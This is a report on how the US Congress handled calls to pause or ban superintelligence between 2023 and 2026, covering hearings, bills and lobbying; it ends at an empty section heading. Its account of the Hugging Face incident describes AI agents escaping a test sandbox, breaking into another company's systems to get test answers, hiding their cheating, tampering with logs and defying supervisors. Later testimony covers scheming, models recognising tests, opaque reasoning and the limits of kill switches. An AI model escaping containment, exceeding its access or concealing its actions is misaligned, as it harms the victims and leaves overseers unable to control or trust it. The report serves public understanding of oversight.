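# How the US Congress has responded to calls to stop the race to superintelligence

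## What the calls ask for and how Congress can answer

Since 2023, AI researchers, campaigners and employees of AI companies have asked governments to halt, slow or ban the development of AI that surpasses humans. In the United States, acting on these requests falls mostly to Congress, because a lasting and binding halt would almost certainly require a federal law. Members have responded with hearings, letters to the companies and a growing number of bills, with proposals ranging from government testing of AI models to a permanent ban on superintelligence. As of early December 2026, none of these bills had become law.

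### Terms

Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that roughly equals humans across most of them. When OpenAI released its model Astra on September 3, 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

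A ban on superintelligence needs a definition of it, and the definitions in use differ. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organized two of the main calls, means AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", as Hardin (2026) puts it in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, means a mind "smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". Read literally, Sanders's definition excludes a system that outperforms all humans but still follows instructions, which the institute's definition includes.

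Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time, and frontier developers are companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system.

Much of the recent alarm concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Each generation could then build the next faster than humans would have. Misalignment, a gap between what a system pursues and what its developers intended, makes this more worrying because a flaw could pass from one generation to the next before anyone noticed. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This is a step toward recursive self-improvement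 but does not amount to it, because writing code is only part of AI research.

### A ban, a pause, or oversight

A ban is a permanent prohibition on building a kind of AI. A pause is a temporary halt to advanced AI development, usually until rules or an international agreement exist. Sanders asked for both in one post in September 2026, but they would have different effects. A ban on superintelligence lets companies keep improving models that fall short of it, so its effect depends heavily on who decides that a model is about to cross the line. A pause stops work on the next model regardless of its capabilities, so it burdens companies immediately.

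Most of the bills in Congress would leave AI development legal but add some kind of oversight. The FRONTIER Act, which House members proposed in July 2026, is typical. It would require independent audits, reports of serious incidents and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

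Licensing is the strictest form of oversight. It requires a company to get government approval before releasing a model, or even before building it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted licensing rules as early as 2023, along with an independent agency where developers would have to register, according to the news item *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year's end*. An agency that refused every application would in effect have imposed a pause, so oversight and a halt can overlap.

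The SAFE AI Act, a draft from December 2026, comes even closer to a halt. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) argue in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

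### The calls, from 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on March 22, 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". The letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs did not agree quickly. It has drawn 31,810 signatures, but no leading developer paused.

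The letter also made a second, less often quoted list of requests to policymakers: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, an auditing and certification system, public money for safety research, and liability for harm that AI causes. The bills on audits, government testing and liability that members wrote in 2026 are much closer to this list than to the six-month pause.

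The institute went further on October 22, 2025, with the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The unusually varied signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Statement had over 50,000 signatures early on, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the institute's site has since listed 134,015.

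Signatories disagree about whether this is a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The text supports both readings because it has conditions for ending but no end date. A member of Congress could endorse it while voting against a permanent prohibition.

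In 2026 the calls began to come from inside the companies. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to explicitly ask for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the signers "don't want a pause" but want the option of one, with a third party to check that rivals have slowed too (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

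Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

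Two colleagues still at Anthropic backed him, Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

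Critics answered that AI companies hype the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that favor the dominant firms. Coxon told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. That answers the objection in his case, but less fully for Hubinger and Marks, who still worked for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Even so, telling the world that their employer has no plan for controlling its product seems unlikely to help the sale. A more serious problem for legislators is that outsiders cannot check a figure like Hubinger's, which is a personal estimate. Forlini (2026) also complained in *Fortune* that Coxon had left out the essential question of what anyone was supposed to do about the danger.

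Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said Congress should hold hearings and pass the ban he and Sanders had announced five days before the resignation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that within days Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

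### The Hugging Face incident

Coxon's warning was about the future. When members want an example from the present, they usually reach for something that happened two months earlier.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment where the company was testing how well they could hack. They reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. The hacking took place between July 9 and July 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model were responsible.

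OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". The company shut down the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. It also found that the models had entered four accounts on four other online services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its description of events, and two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

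The incident is decent evidence that a leading developer could not reliably contain its own models in 2026, but weak evidence about whether superintelligence would be controllable. OpenAI had weakened the models' usual refusals for the test and prompted them to attempt advanced hacking, so they did not start hacking on their own initiative. OpenAI said they were pursuing "a rather narrow testing goal". People also stopped them, so the episode was not a full loss of control. But nobody had told the models to attack a real company, and the isolation that was supposed to make the test safe failed. Axios reported that the models tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions.

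On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members proposed the FRONTIER Act and an AI Kill Switch Act that would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee wrote to OpenAI on July 31. In a second letter, published by Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026), House members asked the company to release its logs and gave it until August 24 to answer questions. In September, Hawley opened a Senate investigation and called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

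### How a demand becomes law

Letters and investigations don't need a vote in either chamber, which is one reason they come first. A law takes much longer, and a bill can fail at any stage.

Members may begin with a discussion draft, a text they circulate for comment before introducing it. The SAFE AI Act was still at this stage in December 2026. Any member can introduce a bill, which then receives a number and goes to the committee that handles its subject. Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act for himself and Blumenthal on September 29, 2025. It became S. 2938, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

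The committee's chair decides whether to take up the bill. If the chair does, the committee may hold hearings and then a markup, a meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never get a markup. Those that clear committee may still not get a floor vote, because the majority party's leaders control the floor schedule. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

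A bill needs a simple majority to pass the House. In the Senate, ending debate on most legislation takes 60 of the 100 votes. A bill's sponsors look for partners in the other party because of that threshold, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

Senators can skip the hurdle by asking for unanimous consent, but then a single objection can stop the bill. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried this for his AI Emergency Button Act in September 2026 and failed (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). About two weeks later, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A blocked request is therefore weak evidence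 of how the whole Senate would vote.

Budget bills considered under a procedure called reconciliation also avoid the 60-vote requirement. In 2025, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, put a moratorium on state AI regulation in one of these bills. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The Senate voted almost unanimously to remove the moratorium (Roll Call, *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*, 2025).

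Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill expires if it is still unfinished when the two-year Congress ends, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

In the 118th Congress, from January 2023 to January 2025, Republicans held the House and Democrats held the Senate. Republicans have held both chambers in the 119th, which ends on January 3, 2027, but they began it with 53 Senate seats, seven short of the 60 needed to end debate. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. All the AI bills now pending will have expired by then.

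### Main steps in Congress, 2023 to 2026

- May 16, 2023: A Senate Judiciary subcommittee questions Sam Altman about rules for AI.
- July 25, 2023: The subcommittee hears Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei.
- September 2023: Hawley and Blumenthal propose licensing for AI companies.
- September 17, 2024: The subcommittee hears former OpenAI insiders.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate strips the moratorium on state AI rules from the budget bill.
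- September 29, 2025: Hawley and Blumenthal introduce S. 2938, on testing advanced AI.
- July 23, 2026: House members propose the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.
- September 3, 2026: Sanders and Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence.
- September 10, 2026: News breaks of Hawley's investigation of OpenAI.
- Mid-September 2026: An objection blocks Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act.
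- Late September 2026: A Republican objection blocks Warner's AI safety bill.
- Early December 2026: Senator Adam Schiff announces the MONITOR Act, a licensing bill.
- Early December 2026: Three House members release the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft.

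## Hearings, briefings and lobbying on the danger of superintelligence

The Senate hearings that dealt most directly with losing control of AI took place in the Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Blumenthal chaired it in 2023 and 2024, and Hawley was its senior Republican. The witnesses disagreed about how close the danger was, but hardly any told the senators to leave the industry alone.

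### The Judiciary hearings of 2023 and 2024

On May 16, 2023, the subcommittee heard Sam Altman, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. Altman said the benefits of OpenAI's products so far vastly outweighed the risks, but that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models". He asked for a new agency to license the most capable models, and for safety tests and independent audits. He suggested, for example, testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet.

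Testifying under oath on May 16, Altman put no probability on a catastrophe, and the senators did not press him for one. Blumenthal quoted a 2015 line in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman may have had the effect on jobs in mind, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and Altman answered the question about jobs. Altman said that the industry could do significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", only after Marcus pointed out that he had still not told the senators his worst fear. Two weeks later, Altman signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

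Marcus had signed the pause letter, published less than two months earlier. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, but he preferred safety standards to a fixed pause. Blumenthal thought a moratorium was unrealistic because the rest of the world would not stop. Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. The mood was much friendlier than at earlier hearings with the heads of Meta and TikTok, and Kennedy even asked Altman about working for the proposed agency.

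At the hearing of July 25, 2023, Dario Amodei told the subcommittee that Anthropic had spent six months studying biological risks with outside experts. Extrapolating from the models of the day, he saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. He considered the danger of fully autonomous systems longer-term. Yoshua Bengio was more worried about that danger. He said he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or a few decades. He was most troubled by the possibility that it would arrive in less than five years, because that would leave too little time to prepare.

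Stuart Russell asked how people could keep power forever over systems more powerful than themselves. He said companies would not stop on their own because of the cash value of AGI, which he estimated at $14 quadrillion or more. He recommended, among other rules, a mandatory kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or replicated itself. There was still no such rule three years later, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

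Blumenthal told the July witnesses he had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency that would also invest in countermeasures against out-of-control autonomous AI. This was a considerable shift from his question about jobs ten weeks earlier.

Amodei's forecast is one of the few from these hearings that anyone can now check. In May 2025, within the period he gave, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. This supports the forecast, though the evidence came from his own company and was a precaution rather than an actual attack.

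On September 17, 2024, the subcommittee heard from four people who had left the industry or fallen out with it. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, said AGI could come in as little as three years and that nobody knew how to make it safe. He also said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models.

Helen Toner, who sat on the OpenAI board that briefly fired Altman in 2023, told senators that outsiders tended to dismiss human-level AI as science fiction or marketing. She said many people inside the leading companies expected to build it in ten or twenty years, and some in one to three. Insiders like Toner are well placed to report what people at the companies believe, but those beliefs may be wrong. The other two witnesses, Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly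 of Meta, spent more of their time on present harms and on what companies should disclose.

Blumenthal said machines as smart as people were no longer science fiction, and he repeated a prediction that they could arrive in one to three years. When he spoke, though, the 118th Congress had less than four months left.

### Schumer's Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, was running a parallel series of AI Insight Forums, which were closed to the public. He organized them with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Schumer hoped to pass bipartisan legislation within a year, Fortune (2023) reported when the first forum met on September 13. He invited all 100 senators, and the guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, along with civil rights and labor leaders.

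Hawley disliked the guest list and called the event "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" (Fortune, 2023). He had a point about who got the most attention, but later forums had a broader mix of guests. The second, on October 24, had 23 experts, including Marc Andreessen, an investor who strongly opposes AI regulation, and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute.

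In *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*, Tegmark told the Washington Examiner that superintelligence could arrive within three years. He distinguished such systems, which would "make humans completely obsolete", from commercial products like ChatGPT. He wanted a new agency to set safety standards and companies to prove their products safe, as makers of biotechnology must. He said that he had tried to bring up superintelligence in the room, but that another speaker had advised against discussing it there.

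Tegmark's three years ended in October 2026 without any system that experts generally accept as superintelligent. He had said "could", so this doesn't refute him. But a member of Congress who heard such forecasts in 2023 might discount later ones, even though AI improved enormously in between.

His complaint that the subject was unwelcome also needs some qualification. The eighth forum, on December 6, was about risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Bengio and Russell took part, as did Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has argued for decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst, submitted a statement objecting to talk of "God-like" AI, arguing that such religious metaphors polarize the debate and that critics had used them against earlier sciences such as genetic engineering.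 This is a reasonable warning about language, but it doesn't address whether anyone could control such a system, which was Bengio and Russell's worry.

Senator Young was "frankly a little surprised" at how little the senators differed on the role of government, Fortune (2023) reported in December. But agreeing was easy in closed meetings, where nobody had to vote on a text. In May 2024, Schumer's group published a roadmap instead of a bill. The group asked for $32 billion a year for AI research and development, and left most of the rules to the committees. It recommended that the committees define AGI, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and then design a policy.

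The 118th Congress held nine forums and three all-senator briefings, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, and many of the advances senators learned about there are now obsolete. The forums probably improved senators' general knowledge, but they led to no law restricting AI development.

### A change of tone in 2025

After Republicans took the Senate in January 2025, the subject moved to the Commerce Committee under Ted Cruz, who wanted to know how the United States could stay ahead. Altman testified there that May with executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave. Tampa Free Press' *US Warned* reported that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". He had proposed licensing two years earlier, but he now said that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

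In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the senators and witnesses treated AI as no more than an important but normal technology. Mowshowitz is a committed advocate for taking the risk of extinction from AI seriously, but his complaint is consistent with Altman's change of position and the hearing's title, which was about "winning the AI race".

In June 2025, the senior Democrat on a House committee on China warned the committee of a "rogue AI army", as *Congress Asks Better Questions* recounts. In 2026, some House members held a roundtable where experts openly disagreed. According to Rep. Min's office, Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank generally skeptical of regulating technology, said, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He still wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously,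 because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work".

### Sanders's private briefing

Bernie Sanders said at an April 2026 event with American and Chinese scientists that the Senate had had "no serious discussion" of the threat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. His remark was unfair to Blumenthal and Hawley, but closer to the truth for the Senate as a whole.

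Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September gave Sanders an opportunity to warn other senators about AI. The next day, Axios published details of a letter in which he invited them to a private briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. Curi (2026) reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* that the briefing would last an hour on the afternoon of September 16. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face incident.

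Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the program, whereas Schumer had given the companies the most prominent places. Their absence spared senators a sales pitch, but it also left nobody to argue that the danger was exaggerated. Cotra was perhaps the most useful choice of the three, because she could describe what OpenAI's models had actually done.

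Hinton attended, and on the way out he said Congress had "one year, perhaps" to set limits, according to *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (Fourlis, 2026). He had previously put the chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, a figure also cited on the Senate floor. Tegmark came away encouraged. In an interview for *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026), he said lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously and called for an "FDA for AI". He was describing his own campaign, so his impression is weak evidence of the Senate's views. The meeting was private, and we can't tell from Sanders's invitation to his colleagues how many of them came, or how many were Republicans.

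That same evening, John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill requiring AI companies to have a kill switch, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Kennedy said there was "no appetite in my caucus to do anything", according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Paul said it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the floor, and that Congress should first hear from people who work in it. He also doubted that every search engine and drug-prescription tool needed an off switch.

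Hinton doubted that Kennedy's bill, which Paul thought went too far, would be enough. He told CNN that week that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). The usual reason for this view is that a system much smarter than its operators could find ways to stop them from using the switch.

### The Rogue AI hearing

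Two weeks later, on September 30, 2026, a subcommittee of the committee Paul chairs held a hearing that was something like the debate he had asked for. Hawley leads the panel, the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. The hearing was titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks."

Hawley had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, which left two full working days before the Wednesday hearing. It also said it had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The short notice is a fair excuse for missing one hearing, but the meetings are a poor substitute for testimony, which is given in public and under oath. The day before the hearing, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson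 met AI executives behind closed doors at the White House.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave the most detailed account of the Hugging Face incident that Congress had heard. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, copies of its models that act on their own, for the hacking test. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the break-in. The agents found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days hiding it, including by trying to interfere with logs. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). In July, OpenAI had described the incident much more mildly, as models pursuing a narrow testing goal.

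Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, meaning knowingly deceiving people while pursuing other goals. He told senators that researchers already see this behavior and that models are improving faster than the tools for monitoring them. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies while the companies develop and use their models.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could not interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. In the previous year, researchers had found that one OpenAI model reasoned partly in something other than English, which they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said training another model to translate would be a "very brittle solution" because people would then have to trust the translator.

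#### Kokotajlo's forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, spoke most directly about superintelligence. He defined it as AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper. He said OpenAI and Anthropic plan to build it by automating AI research. According to him, AI already writes almost all the code at such companies, and they are starting to train it to do the rest of the research. He put the chance that they succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50% (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

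He went on to describe what a company might look like afterwards. Today people manage AI systems roughly as a manager supervises employees. After automation, they would be more like a board of directors over a company staffed entirely by AI, relying on explanations that AI wrote. Meanwhile it would become harder to notice misaligned systems, for three reasons:

- Models increasingly know when people are testing them, so good behavior in a test says little about behavior elsewhere.
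- Researchers can often see what a model is planning by reading its written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable.
- Models are becoming superhuman at hacking, which would help them to cover their tracks.

The 50% is a personal guess about automated research, not a probability of extinction or superintelligence. Hobbhahn told the same hearing that frontier labs could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, so the two witnesses broadly agreed. But they come from a fairly small community of researchers who read each other's work, and the panel had no skeptic to question their timelines. The argument about oversight depends less on the date, because it applies whenever companies hand their research to systems they can't reliably check.

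Kokotajlo asked Congress for more transparency from AI companies and for a shift of computing power away from AI research and development. He complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on site. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. He also cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development. He said that cutting this share to, say, 10% would slow the race significantly, and that the freed computing power could go to safety research or cheaper products.

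This is a middle course between a pause and ordinary oversight. Companies could keep selling AI and could still improve it, but more slowly. Regulators would need to know how companies use their computers, and a company could be tempted to relabel research as something else. Kokotajlo said that if the companies were really slowing down, the trend lines of progress toward automated research should bend downward.

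#### Ohm on existing law

Hawley was more interested in who pays for the damage. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, and he planned to put that principle into a bill. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained that victims can already sue under state law for negligence or for a defective product, and that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. He thought the common law was flexible enough to cope with new technologies.

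Criminal law fits less well, because hacking statutes typically require proof of intent and legislators wrote them with human hackers in mind. When an AI agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack, prosecutors may not find a person who intended the crime. Ohm therefore urged senators to consider strict liability for cases where AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm even if nobody can prove carelessness.

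Ohm expected "a lot of confusing case law" if no new law passed. One case had begun the day before the hearing, when Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face incident, under the state's computer-access law. The group asked for a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, but did not seek money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

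Liability would probably make companies more careful about break-ins of this kind, but it is much weaker protection against the danger Kokotajlo described. A company can't pay more than it owns, and after a full loss of control there may be no court to order payment.

#### The senators' replies

At the hearing, Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public and said that voluntary commitments from companies were no longer enough. Blumenthal urged support for S. 2938, his bill with Hawley on testing advanced AI. Among the Republicans, Ashley Moody of Florida asked about incident reporting and transparency, while Joni Ernst of Iowa and Rick Scott of Florida mostly stressed competition with China. Hawley was the only Republican there to argue strongly for new rules on the companies.

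Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems, focused on present threats. His example came from Monterrey, Mexico, where an attacker used AI against a water utility. The AI pointed the attacker to the utility's control network and quickly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said AI was speeding up familiar attacks more than creating new ones, and that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. Senators can address that shortage without taking a position on superintelligence.

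### Lobbying by campaigners and companies

Much of the effort to persuade Congress happens outside hearings and is hard to measure. Federal law requires organizations that employ lobbyists to file quarterly reports listing the issues they worked on and whether they contacted the House or the Senate, but not which members they met. Counts of meetings therefore usually come from the groups that held them, which have a reason to report a high number.

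Several groups seek a halt by different means. The Future of Life Institute has the best access to senior lawmakers, mainly through Tegmark. He gave the Insight Forum five policy recommendations in a 2023 written statement and addressed senators again at Sanders's briefing. MIRI tries to persuade officials with technical and legal arguments, and in 2025 it published a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence. PauseAI US relies on volunteers, who write to their representatives and visit their offices. Federal reporting rules don't cover such contacts from ordinary constituents.

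ControlAI, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, briefs lawmakers and runs a website that helps voters write to them. It developed this approach in Britain, where it had won the support of more than 100 parliamentarians by the end of 2025. The tally is ControlAI's own, but anyone can check it because the supporters' names are public. A list of named supporters is better evidence of support than a count of meetings, since a lawmaker may take a meeting out of politeness.

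OpenAI's count of "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" is relatively weak evidence. The company gave it while explaining why its chief executive would not testify, and didn't say whom it had met or what it had asked for. If the number is even roughly right, however, OpenAI was meeting members of Congress more than once a week when Congress was most alarmed.

Companies and campaigners may also be asking for some of the same things. OpenAI said it wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". As early as 2023, Tegmark complained that industry lobbyists were citing China to steer Congress away from regulation. Both accounts could be true, because a company can support a rule on audits and oppose one that would slow it down.

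### What the testimony changed

The May 2023 hearing produced the clearest results. A month later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, an issue they had raised with Altman at the hearing. Cruz blocked the bill that December when Hawley asked for unanimous consent to pass it. The two senators' September 2023 licensing proposal also closely followed what Altman had asked for in May and witnesses had discussed in July. Blumenthal planned more hearings, hoping that colleagues who understood the technology would legislate faster, according to *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year's end*. Congress did not move faster, and the licensing plan never became law.

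The 2024 insiders' hearing may have helped lead to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025. Saunders and Toner had both called for protecting employees who report dangers. But Grassley had been questioning OpenAI about its secrecy agreements before they testified, so the hearing was at most one cause.

The attempt to stop states from regulating AI followed the 2025 Commerce hearing within weeks. Cruz already favored light regulation, and after Altman's testimony he could cite a famous witness in support. Hearings can help opponents of regulation as easily as supporters, since the chair picks the subject and most of the witnesses.

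In September 2026, members of Congress had announced or begun drafting their bills before the testimony took place. Sanders and Greg Casar announced their ban on September 3, 13 days before the briefing, in a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. They unveiled the bill itself a week after the briefing, as PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported, so Hinton and the others may have drawn some attention to it but did not inspire it. Hawley likewise announced his liability bill the day before the Rogue AI hearing. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties were drafting a separate safety bill, which could appear within a week.

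Kokotajlo's proposal to slow automated research more closely resembles the growth limits in the SAFE AI Act, drafted two months later. His testimony was not necessarily the source, because "Pacing the Frontier" had raised the same idea in July.

Members appear to have responded more quickly to events than to witnesses. House members proposed two bills within two days of OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, and after Coxon's resignation a House Democrat told Solender that Congress should "act with urgency" (*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). But two days is little time to write a bill on frontier AI, so the sponsors probably had much of the text ready. Ideas such as audits, licensing and kill switches had been in the hearing record since 2023.

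## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill to test advanced AI

Hawley and Blumenthal proposed less regulation in 2025 than they had in 2023. Their earlier proposal would have required AI companies to get a license. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would instead require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. The department would then advise Congress on permanent rules.

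The senators presented the bill as a general protection against careless companies. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Sen. Josh Hawley's office, Hawley said that national security, civil liberties and labor protections must not "take a back seat to AI", and Blumenthal said companies had rushed unsafe products to market. Neither senator's statement mentioned superintelligence, but the bill defines it and would have the department propose ways to prevent it.

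### Which systems and developers the bill covers

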